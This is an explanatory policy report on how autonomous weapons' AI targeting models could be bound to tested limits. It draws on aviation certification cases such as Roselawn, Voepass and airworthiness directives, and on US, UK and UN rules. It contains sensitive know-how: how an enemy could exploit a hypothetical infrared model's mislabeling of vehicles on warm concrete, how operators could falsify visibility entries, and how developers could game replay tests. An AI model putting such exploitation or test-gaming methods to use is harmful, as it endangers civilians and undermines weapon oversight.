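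The command added that its pilots must never fly directly into lightning unless the mission requires flying through a thunderstorm. Two years earlier, the program office had described the Air Force's general rule without that exception. With the exception, the decision depends on how important someone thinks the mission is, which the engineers who tested the nitrogen tubes cannot measure.

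## Who could bind commanders to a targeting model's limits

American commanders must already use autonomous weapons in ways consistent with how the weapons were tested. But nobody is required to turn the test results into numerical limits that crews must obey. A commander could therefore follow Pentagon policy and still have no visibility limit for the infrared model.

### What the Pentagon requires now

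The Department of Defense's policy, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected.

The limits page for the infrared model requires the operator to identify each vehicle before an attack, so the munition would count as semi-autonomous. If the operator sent the munition to attack any tracked armor it could find, it would count as autonomous, because the department doesn't accept a class of targets, or even one model of tank, as a specific group.

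Both kinds of weapon must undergo hardware and software checks and realistic tests, including tests against an enemy who adapts. They must also complete an attack within a time, an area and other "environmental and operational constraints" that match the commander's and operator's intent. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing.

Suppose the munition starts its dive 1,000 meters from a tank, at 50 meters per second. Five seconds later, the tank leaves the fields the commander specified and enters a village. The software could ask the operator whether to continue, and the operator would have less than 15 seconds to answer. If jamming had cut the link, the munition would have to break off the attack.

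These constraints, however, depend on the commander's intentions, not on the test results. If a commander intends to attack in thick fog, the constraints don't rule it out. Another paragraph partly addresses this by requiring combatant commanders, the officers who run US operations in a region or a specialized field, to use these weapons in a manner consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. That is the nearest American counterpart to the rule that requires pilots to follow the flight manual, but it is much less exact. A commander could take "consistent with testing" to mean staying inside the tested conditions, or just using the weapon for the same general purpose.

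Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must verify that there is a system for detecting changes that could contribute to failures, whether in the environment, the data inputs or the weapon's use. The infrared munition would not need this review because it is semi-autonomous.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive has no procedure for a brigade that wants to use an approved weapon in fog, where the weapon failed its tests. It also sets no maximum error rate, although it assigns a senior research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

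Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons, and noted that it did not radically change the original 2012 policy.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for rigorous testing and for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but lets the Pentagon decide which barriers are unnecessary.

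The memorandum defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and a validity limit describes those conditions. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A developer who argued that a model was robust enough to need no limits would have to support that with tests outside the intended conditions, and the infrared model failed many such tests.

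A week later Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps combat veteran, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that a host country might respond by restricting American bases or overflights. An enemy would then have a reason to cause such an incident by manipulating a hastily fielded weapon. With the infrared model, an enemy who had learned about warm concrete would only need to park buses on it. Gallego also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze these risks, and asked for answers by June 26.

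The updated directive was due on September 3. No new version had been made public by early December, though the Pentagon may have changed its rules without publishing them. The department has said little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

Congress has already enacted a requirement that the Pentagon notify the defense committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The notice must give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration. Congress therefore learns of a waiver afterwards and has no part in granting it.

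The Senate Armed Services Committee went further in June 2026 by approving a draft defense bill that would write the senior review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the draft would also require records of how a weapon selected its targets and a central database of failures and near misses. It was uncertain whether the draft would get through Congress. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

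### British policy and the United Nations draft

Britain's main policy on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It directs teams in the ministry and the armed forces to apply the ministry's ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life, including in testing, and makes named senior officers responsible for this. It governs how people develop and check AI in general, so a British crew would have to find a particular model's limits elsewhere, perhaps in a document like the Release to Service.

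An international group of government experts has been drafting rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the July 2026 draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft would prohibit the use of such weapons where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the laws of war require. It would also require testing in realistic and varied environments, and target identification that is adequately predictable and reliable. The group's chair later circulated a revised draft, according to the United Nations meeting record (2026).

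An earlier draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), has a passage that resembles a limits page. Under it, states would restrict the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make on its own. These restrictions would cap the damage from a bad model, but none concerns whether the model can identify targets reliably in the conditions where it is used. For example, an attack could meet the time and area limits in fog even if the developer had never tested the model in fog.

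The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This restriction would exclude the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. The infrared model would meet the restriction if its labels are right, because it detects only armor.

In November 2026 the treaty's members met in Geneva but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave the experts two more years to write an instrument and put off deciding whether it would be binding, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". The conference decides by consensus, so the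 objections of Russia and the United States could block an agreement.

| Text | Duty to test | Limit on use | Force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes | Use must be consistent with testing and approval; no figures | Binds the Pentagon and its forces, unless a new version has replaced it |
| NSPM-11 | Yes | None for a particular weapon | Binds US agencies |
| JSP 936 | Yes | None for a particular model | Binds the UK ministry and forces |
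| UN draft | Yes | No use where users cannot anticipate and limit the effects | Not in force |

The laws of war already forbid commanders from making indiscriminate attacks, and the prohibition in the UN draft reflects that rule. A prosecutor could apply it to a commander who used the infrared model in fog, but would have to prove that the attack was indiscriminate. If a binding page prohibited use when visibility was below 2.6 kilometers, the weather report would be enough to show a breach.

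### What a binding limit would still need

#### An authority outside the program

The Pentagon's operational test office already works outside the programs that buy weapons, and it evaluates the tests of the programs it oversees. It can recommend a delay, as it did with F-35A training, but the service can go ahead anyway. To issue limits for targeting models, the office would need the power to withhold approval, and its decisions would have to cover semi-autonomous weapons too. It would also need enough engineers, but Liang reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds.

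The services' airworthiness authorities could bind commanders to a targeting model's limits, since they already write limits and answer urgent requests. But they would have to start judging whether labels are correct as well as whether the munition flies safely.

#### Lockouts in the weapon

The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill from Adam Schiff, would require constraints on a weapon's targets, area, time and context that the weapon could not widen without explicit human authorization. An unmanned weapon that lost its communications could not select and attack anything that an operator had not already selected. The bill had only been introduced in June 2026 and is not law.

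The infrared munition could check its position, the date and the software version, as well as range and viewing angle. The operator would have to type in the visibility from the station's report, and an operator who wants to attack when visibility is 2 kilometers can type 3. The software should therefore record the entry so that an auditor can compare it with the station's log.

The approving authority should hold the codes that change a lockout. If the brigade held them, the lockout would constrain it no more than a written rule would. Leaving them with the developer alone would conflict with the White House memorandum, which tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that forces depend on.

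A faulty lockout would do less harm in the munition than in an airliner. Flight software acting on a bad sensor reading can push the nose down, but the munition's software would only hide the model's label. The operator could still steer the munition and identify vehicles by eye, so a lockout that nobody in the brigade can override is easier to justify.

#### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A lockout can only enforce limits that someone has written. A monitor tries to detect images unlike those the network was trained on, even if nobody has specified the difference. The simplest kind flags an image if the network's score for its highest-scoring label is low. Another kind compares the activity inside the network with the activity that training images produced, and flags the image if the two are far apart. The developer has to choose a threshold for either kind.

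These monitors miss many unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) compared many monitors on everyday photographs in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Given a familiar image and a similar but unfamiliar one, the simplest monitor ranked the unfamiliar one as stranger about 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

That figure can be converted into a rate of misses if the monitor's scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of equal width. An accuracy of 76 percent then means that the centers of the curves are about one standard deviation apart:

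| Share of unfamiliar images the monitor flags | Share it misses | Share of familiar images it flags by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 74% | 5% |
| 90% | 10% | 61% |

The first setting would give no warning for nearly three quarters of the unfamiliar vehicles. The second would warn operators about most ordinary vehicles, and they would soon ignore the warnings. Thermal images may give better or worse results, so the authority would need to test the monitor on scenes the developer had kept out of training, such as those with snow or combine harvesters.

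A monitor is still worth having, because catching a quarter of the unfamiliar images is better than catching none. But an operator might treat the lack of a warning as approval, and the monitor would probably give no warning at the bus depot. The authority shouldn't relax any written limit on the grounds that the munition has a monitor.

#### Logs, audits and penalties

Schiff's bill would require records of target selection data, decision logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough to review the attack later. For the infrared model, each record would need the image, the label and its score, the model version, the range, the viewing angle, the visibility entry and any warning. The auditors of these records should come from outside both the brigade and the program that bought the model.

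They would also need to find out what the munition hit. A log can show a range of 900 meters and the label "tracked armor", but not whether the vehicle was a tank. Someone would have to check a sample of the attacks against other evidence, such as later drone footage.

US service members can already be court-martialed for violating a lawful order or regulation. The same would apply to a limits page if a commander with the necessary authority issued it as an order. Airlines learn from flight data partly because the FAA seldom punishes violations it finds there, and the same approach could work for an operator who drifts 50 meters past the range limit and reports it. An operator who deliberately enters false visibility data should be treated differently.

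The U.S. Senate bill would also make a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, but it defines this person as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. That could be a general who had never heard of the attack. Accountability for a breach of the limits should start with whoever ordered or made the attack knowing that the conditions were outside those limits.

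### One waiver decision

At 8 one September evening, a brigade asks to use the infrared model below its visibility limit. The limits page prohibits use below 2.6 kilometers, and the nearest weather station reports visibility of 2 kilometers in fog. The fog will probably last until 9. The brigade expects 40 enemy tanks to move along a road through open farmland sometime before 4 a.m.

The request goes to the waiver authority named in the rules, a general at the theater headquarters who has no part in the brigade's operation. A duty engineer from the approving authority supplies the evidence. With the 30 percent allowance for weather reports, the true visibility may be only 2 ÷ 1.3, or about 1.5 kilometers. In the cell for visibility of 1 to 2 kilometers, a range of 500 to 1,000 meters, angles of 30 to 60 degrees and open ground, the model mislabeled 12 of 299 non-targets, or 4 percent. With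 95 percent confidence, the true rate is below 6.4 percent.

The operator will still look at each vehicle. In trials in similar fog, however, operators failed to catch half of the model's false labels. The general can therefore estimate the harm:

expected attacks on civilian vehicles = civilian vehicles × misidentification rate × share of false labels that operators miss

A surveillance drone has been watching the road. About 100 civilian vehicles will probably use it before a curfew at midnight, and about 5 after that. At the cautious rate, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles before midnight is 100 × 0.064 × 0.5 = 3.2. After midnight it is 5 × 0.064 × 0.5 = 0.16, or roughly a 15 percent chance of attacking at least one.

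The brigade estimates that its operators would find 25 of the 40 tanks with the label and 15 without it. The general approves the request only for the hours after midnight. If the tanks come earlier, the crews can still use the munition with the label hidden, but they may miss some tanks they would have found with it.

| Entry | Waiver |
|---|---|
| Limit waived | No use of the label below 2.6 km of reported visibility |
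| Reason for the limit | 12 errors in 299 trials; true rate may be as high as 6.4 percent |
| Reason for the waiver | 40 tanks expected before 4 a.m.; fog likely until 9 a.m. |
| Scope | One brigade, one marked stretch of road, midnight to 4 a.m., 500 to 1,000 m, 30 to 60 degrees |
| Stop if | The station reports less than 1.3 km, the surveillance drone leaves, or more than 5 civilian vehicles appear |
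| Responsible | Names of the general and the duty engineer |
| Afterwards | All logs and the drone's footage go to the approving authority within 24 hours |

All the other limits stay in force. The 1.3-kilometer figure comes from applying the weather allowance to the bottom of the tested band, because there are no results below 1 kilometer. The general could not have approved use over snow in this way, because there are no results for snow either.

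The estimate might still be wrong. It assumes that the vehicles on the road resemble the non-targets in the tests, and the true rate would be higher if families were leaving on tractors. The numbers also can't determine how many tanks are worth a 15 percent chance of hitting a civilian vehicle. But with the numbers available, the general has to decide that openly, and an auditor can later compare the estimate with what happened.

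The reporting law covers waivers under Directive 3000.09, so the Pentagon would have to notify Congress of this waiver only if a new version of the directive, or its successor, included the limits page and this procedure.

### Certification and the law of a particular attack

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, made the best-known case for certifying autonomous weapons in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Meaningful Human Control or Meaningful Human Certification?* (2019). Many governments and campaigners want "meaningful human control" over each use of force. Cummings replied that people under stress also misidentify targets, so human control does not guarantee a good decision. She proposed "meaningful human certification", in which people would certify a weapon only after rigorous testing showed that it performs at least as well as humans do.

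Her comparison with humans shows a weakness in the infrared model's fixed standard of 1 percent. If the model mislabels 4 percent of buses in fog but operators without it mislabel 8 percent, hiding the label could lead to more attacks on buses. An authority ought to test operators on the same images, with and without the label, before it sets the limit. The results might support a looser limit in some cells and show that in others operators do worse with the label because they trust it too much.

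Critics of certification answer that it cannot settle whether a particular attack is lawful. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and both can change within minutes. The model may correctly label a tank that is parked beside a crowded clinic, has a surrendering crew, or belongs to the operator's own side. None of these labels would count as a misidentification by the model's definition, so even a misidentification rate of zero would not prevent an unlawful or disastrous attack.

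The critics are right that someone still has to assess the attack. The test results on the page can inform a commander's judgment by showing how likely the label is to be wrong, but they can't replace that judgment. The December 2025 UN draft accordingly includes a human assessment of legal obligations. Certification and human control conflict mainly when someone offers one as a replacement for the other. The infrared model's page requires the operator to stay within the tested conditions and to identify the vehicle.

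### The cost of delay

Soldiers can die because a useful weapon arrives late. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, partly because the Pentagon's system for buying weapons was not keeping up with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The White House also says rivals are deploying their own autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight.

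Speed matters most in defense against incoming drones, where waiting for a better test may mean losing a base. Directive 3000.09 already exempts operator-supervised weapons from the senior review if they defend bases, vehicles or ships against sudden attacks by objects such as drones. The case for speed is weaker for a munition that searches for vehicles on roads that civilians use.

Testing all 72 cells of the infrared model would take 538 days at 40 trials a day, and few commanders would wait that long. But the authority could approve some cells before testing the rest. The ten cells on the limits page needed 2,990 trials, or about 75 days. Written limits would let the army field the model in those ten cells while testing continued. The Pentagon wants the new command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up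 Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A team that started in early December 2026 would have 300 days until then, enough to test about 40 cells if weather caused no delays.

### Who bears the risk

A pilot who flies too fast is sitting in the airplane. An operator who uses the infrared model in fog may be several kilometers from the bus it hits, and may never learn that it was a bus. A simple formula for what a breach can cost the person who decides on it shows why this matters:

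expected personal cost = p × H × s + d × F

Here p is the chance that the breach causes harm, H is the size of the harm, s is the share that falls on the person deciding, d is the chance that someone discovers the breach, and F is the penalty. For the pilot, s is high, so the first term discourages most breaches even without inspections. For the operator, s is close to zero when the victims are strangers, so almost all the deterrence must come from detection and penalties. If auditors read only one log in 50, d is about 2 percent. Software that compares every log with the limits could raise d to nearly 100 percent for breaches of the range and viewing angle limits.

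The formula leaves out conscience, which is a serious omission. Many soldiers would take great care to avoid killing civilians even if nobody checked, and some suffer for years after a mistake. But an operator can only feel responsible for a death that someone reports, which is another reason to find out what each munition hit.

The victims of friendly fire belong to the same force, so commanders will probably accept limits that protect their own vehicles more readily than limits that protect foreign traffic. Gallego's first question to Hegseth was about American service members. However, the infrared model's limits offer them little protection, because American tanks are also tracked armor.

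Obeying a limit also has worse consequences in war. An airliner that diverts loses time and fuel, whereas a brigade that holds its fire in fog may face the same tanks the next day. An emergency exception would also distribute risk differently. When a captain lands overweight because of smoke in the cabin, the people who benefit are mostly the people put at risk. When a brigade commander breaks the visibility limit, the brigade benefits but the people on the road bear the risk, so someone outside the brigade should decide whether to waive the limit.

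The outsider is also biased, toward refusing waivers. A general at a distant headquarters may face an inquiry for approving a waiver that leads to a family's death, but probably won't for refusing one and leaving a brigade to fight 40 tanks. The rules should therefore require an answer within a fixed time, perhaps two hours, and written reasons for refusals as well as approvals.

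## Changing the limits after accidents, retraining or enemy adaptation

A waiver sets a limit aside for a few hours, but to change the limit permanently, an authority has to replace a page in every copy of the manual. The FAA made such a change in about three months in 2026, when 5G phone towers in Canada threatened to disrupt airliners' height readings, but it took twenty years after a fatal crash to widen the icing conditions that new airplanes are tested against.

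### How an airworthiness directive adds or removes a limit

When a manufacturer revises a flight manual, owners of airplanes already in service don't always have to adopt the revision. The FAA can require them to by issuing an airworthiness directive, a federal regulation that applies to particular aircraft or equipment. It does this when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. The directive specifies the aircraft, the work and the deadline. If the work is to insert a new limit in the manual, section 91.9 requires crews to obey that limit.

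The 5G directive concerned radio altimeters, which measure an airplane's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Automatic landing depends on them, and 5G networks transmit on nearby frequencies. Canada had kept transmitters away from its busiest runways since July 2023. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) describes what happened when Canada decided to relax that protection:

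| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Late March | Canada's aviation authority tells the FAA that the protected zones will end on July 1 |
| June 30 | The FAA publishes the directive |
| July 1 | The directive takes effect; an affected airplane needs the new limits in its manual before its next flight in Canadian airspace |
| August 14 | Public comments close |

The new page prohibits automatic landings and several kinds of low-visibility approach in Canada. An owner can remove these limits by fitting a filter or a better altimeter, which costs up to $120,000 per airplane. Airlines must make this modification to fly there at all. Bad height readings also set off false warnings in other systems, and the FAA was concerned that crews who heard them repeatedly would stop reacting.

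The tested performance of these airplanes no longer applied because the radio environment was different, even though nothing on the airplanes had broken or changed. This is the aviation equivalent of distribution shift. The infrared model could likewise need a new limit if farmers in its approved region bought a new kind of tracked tractor.

Directives usually take longer. On a Falcon 2000EX business jet, both main electrical supplies failed after the crew extended the flaps on an approach. EASA ordered a manual change on February 19, 2025. The FAA proposed the same change in September 2025 and published it on April 6, 2026, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Dassault Aviation Airplanes* (2026). It took effect 35 days later, almost 15 months after the European order, although it required one hour of paperwork per airplane. The change added an emergency procedure but no new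 limit, and the FAA evidently saw no need to skip public comment.

### An icing envelope drawn from limited measurements

The rules for flight in icing show what can happen when test conditions omit something that occurs in nature. Between 1946 and 1950, researchers from the US Weather Bureau and NACA, NASA's predecessor, flew through winter clouds with rotating cylinders of several diameters. They calculated the clouds' water content and drop size from the ice that built up on each cylinder.

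In 1949 two of the researchers recommended design values based on such measurements. They wrote that progress had been "handicapped by the lack of sufficient data", a passage quoted in icinganalysis' *NACA-TN-1855* (2023), a page on an icing research website. Their values became the basis for much of Appendix C, the part of the airworthiness rules that defines the icing conditions for certification. It sets bounds on water content, drop size, temperature and cloud width. In layered clouds, the average drop may be up to 40 microns across.

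Appendix C omits freezing drizzle and freezing rain. According to the FAA's *Avions de Transport Regional 72-212*, a review of the Roselawn accident, very little was known about such large drops when the research was done. But the 1949 paper did include freezing rain as one of its four classes of icing weather, with the other three for types of cloud, as its summary in icinganalysis' *Abstracts for The Historical Selected Bibliography of NACA-NASA Icing Publications* shows.

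The envelope was meant to include 99 percent of icing encounters. If encounters are independent, an airplane that meets ice 100 times has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of leaving the envelope at least once. The industry assumed that airplanes approved under Appendix C had enough spare capability for the remaining 1 percent, and this proved correct for most large jets.

### The crash at Roselawn

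The assumption was wrong for the ATR 72, a French-Italian propeller airliner. Rubber boots along the front edge of its wings inflate to crack off ice, and its pilots move the ailerons, the roll controls near the wingtips, without hydraulic power.

On October 31, 1994, American Eagle Flight 4184 was circling at 10,000 feet near Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. It flew in and out of freezing drizzle, with some drops as large as 2,000 microns. A drop that size has 125,000 times the mass of a 40-micron drop, so it does not follow the air around the wing and can strike farther back. The deicing boots cleared the wing's front edge but left a ridge of ice behind them, just ahead of the ailerons. The crew had also extended the flaps, which lowered the wing's angle to the airflow and may have let ice form even farther back on the upper surface.

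When the crew retracted the flaps and descended, the angle increased again. The airflow separated behind the ridge and pulled the ailerons over. The airplane rolled 77 degrees to the right within seconds, and the pilots never regained control. All 68 people on board died.

The NTSB found that the airplane had met the certification rules. The NTSB's *Response to Petitions for Reconsideration* (2002) repeats its original conclusion that no airplane should be approved for icing worse than its tests covered, unless the manufacturer can otherwise show that it is safe. The crew could not see the ridge of ice and had no reason to expect a sudden roll. Many crews believed that approval for icing meant approval for all icing.

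Investigators disagreed about whether anyone should have foreseen the crash. Smaller ATR 42s had rolled unexpectedly in severe icing five times since 1988. The NTSB concluded that ATR had understood the cause and had not told operators enough. The FAA replied that those airplanes had stalled without the abnormal aileron forces seen at Roselawn. In 2002, after petitions from ATR and the French authority, the NTSB removed the blame from its main statement of cause and reworded it to describe the ice ridge and the weather outside the envelope. A similar dispute could easily arise over the infrared model if five units reported strange labels near concrete and the developer attributed each report to a dirty lens.

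### Visual cues in 1996, a wider envelope in 2014

After the crash, an Air Force tanker sprayed water ahead of an ATR 72 to produce freezing drizzle, and a ridge of ice formed behind the de-icing boots. Test pilots then flew with artificial ridges in dry air and nearly reproduced the accident. The FAA required larger boots on the ATRs.

In 1996 the FAA issued directives for 27 airplane models with similar controls and deicing boots. Crews could not measure drops in microns, so the directives listed visible signs of severe icing: ice in unusual places, on the wing behind the boots, or farther back than normal on the cone at the center of the propeller. Crews who saw any of these signs had to leave the icing conditions. The directives prohibited using the autopilot while the signs were present, because it might hide changes the crew would otherwise feel in the controls. They also prohibited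 flying a holding pattern in icing with the flaps extended.

Crews could use these limits to recognize that they had left the tested conditions, but only after the ice had begun to form. Operators of the infrared model have no comparable sign.

The FAA's *Airplane and Engine Certification Requirements in Supercooled Large Drop, Mixed Phase* (2014) widened the envelope twenty years after the crash. Its new Appendix O covers freezing drizzle and freezing rain, and applies to new designs that weigh less than 60,000 pounds or have unpowered controls. A manufacturer can show that the airplane is safe in all of these conditions, in some of them, or only for long enough to escape them. In the last case, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supercooled large drop icing conditions* (2022) requires a way to detect that the airplane has entered them.

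Some commenters doubted that there were enough measurements to support the new envelope. The FAA answered that the data were statistically similar to those used to develop Appendix C. It did not use the University of Wyoming's measurements to set the water content values, because the university's aircraft lacked the probes needed to tell drops from ice particles.

Hood and Douglas explain in *Research Needs for Appendix O Supercooled Large Drop Icing* that engineers at Boeing and elsewhere still lack validated tools for testing against the wider icing envelope, so manufacturers rely on comparison with the service history of conventional airplanes. That method doesn't carry over to a novel airplane or a newly trained network, because neither has a comparable history.

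### The Voepass crash in 2024

On August 9, 2024, another ATR 72 stalled in severe icing over Vinhedo, Brazil, and fell in a flat spin, killing all 62 people on board. This crew had the visual cues, a manual that required them to leave severe icing at once, and a computer that monitored the airplane's performance. CENIPA, Brazil's accident investigation center, published its *Final Report* in July 2026.

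The airplane's de-icing boots had failed on earlier flights, but pilots had not recorded the fault. The rules allowed flight with failed boots only away from known or forecast icing. The crew on this flight knew about the fault, and severe icing was forecast at their planned altitude. When the system failed again in the climb, they switched it on and off several times without following the checklist, which required them to leave the icing.

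The computer compared the airplane's drag and speed with the values expected without ice. It displayed the low-level message "cruise speed low" eight times. A stronger alert came 1 minute and 42 seconds before the stall warning, and the last came 13 seconds before. The crew did not respond to any of them.

CENIPA found that Voepass pilots had grown used to the low-level message, which appeared when speed was at least 10 knots below the expected value and there was at least 10 percent extra drag. The company's airplanes often flew too high to maintain the expected speed, so they already met the speed condition and a small increase in drag triggered the message. ATR has since changed the software to compare speed with the minimum safe speed in icing. When its engineers replayed the accident flight, the new version gave a stronger alert 27 minutes earlier than the one the crew received. It is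 uncertain whether this crew would have acted on it, because they ignored many other signs.

The limit against severe icing was sound, but the crew did not follow it and the company had let such deviations become normal. An authority for the infrared model would need to know which kind of failure had occurred. If operators were attacking in fog despite the limits, retraining the network would not solve the problem.

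### Can a manual entry make up for a design fault?

In August 2023 the FAA issued a directive on the Boeing 737 MAX's engine anti-ice system, which sends hot air to the engine inlet to prevent ice. If a crew leaves the system on for more than five minutes in dry air, the inlet can overheat in some conditions and break apart, and pieces could hit the fuselage or a window. Nobody had reported such a failure in service. The directive added a limit to the flight manual requiring crews to switch the system off within five minutes of leaving icing conditions.

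Critics objected that the fault was in the inlet, but the remedy depended on pilots' memory. Pilots have to switch the system on in cloud and remember to switch it off a few minutes later, perhaps while talking to a controller. Even very careful people forget occasionally, and a large fleet gives them many chances to do so. To use invented figures, if crews used the system 500,000 times a year and forgot once in every 1,000 uses, they would break the limit 500 times a year.

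The alternative in 2023 was to ground the fleet or let it fly without the limit until Boeing had redesigned the part. A new page could reach crews in days and probably prevented most of the overheating. The objection was stronger for the smaller MAX 7, which the FAA had not yet certified. No passengers depended on it yet, so waiting for the repair would do much less harm. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that the MAX 7 could enter service with the same fault and the same limit. The union for American Airlines pilots and Senator Tammy Duckworth opposed relying on memory in this way, and Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024.

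A manual limit is therefore a reasonable temporary measure if crews can recognize the condition, have time to act, and know when the repair is due. The 5G directive meets this standard better than the anti-ice limit because airlines must modify the altimeter before flying in Canada.

Suppose someone discovers that warm concrete causes the infrared model to mislabel buses at the depot. The authority could tell operators to check for warm ground under each vehicle, but an operator who is also flying the munition would sometimes forget. A safer measure would be to have the software check the ground temperature and hide the label when the ground is warm. Either measure could begin within days, while the developer retrained the model with pictures of buses on warm concrete.

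### What to test again after retraining

Retraining can correct the model's labels at the depot but introduce errors elsewhere. The network uses the same adjustable numbers for every image, so a change that lowers the score for a bus on concrete may raise the score for a truck in a field. Replacing a cabin seat in an aircraft gives a mechanic no comparable reason to check the rudder.

Aviation regulations depend on separating the parts of an aircraft that a design change affects from the parts it does not. Under section 21.93 of the federal rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major and needs closer review, but the applicant may often keep the older safety standard for parts that the change does not affect. After retraining a network,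 a developer cannot be confident that any part of it is unaffected.

| Change to the infrared model | Possible effect on false "tracked armor" labels | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score threshold | Cannot increase them | Tests with tanks, since the model will miss more |
| Lower score threshold | Can increase them in any cell | Recount from stored scores |
| Same network compressed for a smaller chip | Can change labels near the threshold | Replay all stored images on the new chip |
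| Retraining, even on a few new images | Can change any label | Replay all stored images, then fresh field trials in every approved cell |
| New camera or camera software | Can change every image | New field trials in every approved cell |

Replaying stored images makes retesting the model much faster than retesting an airplane, since a manufacturer can't test a new wing on landings already flown. The 2,990 trials behind the limits page took about 75 days in the field. If the authority kept the recordings, a computer could run the retrained network on all of them in an afternoon.

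The authority should check each cell separately. If the misidentification rate rose from 0.2 to 3 percent in only one of the 72 cells, the average would rise by 2.8 ÷ 72, or about 0.04 percentage points. A developer could truthfully report that retraining had hardly changed the average while one approved cell had become unsafe. Checking 30 images in that cell would miss the problem 40 percent of the time, because 0.97^30 is about 0.40. Replaying all 299 would almost certainly reveal it.

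Replay is a weaker test if the developer can learn from the test images. Suppose the developer submits 20 retrained versions, each with a true error rate of exactly 1 percent in a certain cell and a 5 percent chance of passing there. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The authority should keep the images to itself, limit the number of attempts, and require some fresh trials before it approves a version.

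Developers may object that treating nearly every change as major will discourage them from fixing known faults. This is a serious drawback, because slow approval keeps the faulty version in use. But most of the delay comes from field trials, and a version that passes the replay could replace the old one under narrower limits while those trials continue.

### Tying the limits to a version

Once a page has two versions, a unit can easily have the wrong one. Directives for aircraft software deal with this by naming exact versions. In 2025, hydraulic fluid contaminated an electronic card on an Airbus A350, and the crew lost control of an aileron. The FAA first required replacement parts and restricted which ones mechanics could exchange. Its next directive, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2025), required new software for two sets of flight control computers, which ended the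 earlier restrictions. It also prohibited mechanics from reinstalling older software, because that would bring back the fault.

The manual can contain faulty software too. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Embraer S.A* (2026) addressed an inconsistency in the takeoff calculations of a computerized manual for two Embraer jets. The airplanes needed no repair, but owners had to adopt a new version of the program. The directive took effect on February 17, 2026, 15 days after publication, according to the trade association for aircraft repair stations (ARSA, 2026).

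For the infrared model, the munition should compare its network version with the version named in the loaded limits and hide the label if they differ. Otherwise, a printed page for version 4.2 would look valid beside a munition running 4.3. The authority should ban version 4.2 only if it has become unsafe, because a unit that can't update for a month might do better with the old network and limits than with no label.

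### When limits should expire

Most limits in a flight manual have no expiry date because they depend on properties of the aircraft, such as the strength of its wings. The infrared model's error rate also depends on which vehicles people are driving, so it can change while the software stays the same. The model's approval should therefore end after a fixed period, perhaps six months, or sooner if the unit reports a new vehicle type or camera update.

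An expiry date works only if renewal requires new evidence. At Voepass, mechanics had a fixed number of days to repair certain broken equipment. When a deadline arrived during an overnight stop, they sometimes ran a test and recorded the system as working, so that the fault got a new deadline when it reappeared on the next flight. At other times they replaced a broken part with another they knew was broken. Brazil's regulator had noticed the practice before the crash. A commander who could renew the infrared model's approval by signing a form could likewise keep extending it without new evidence.

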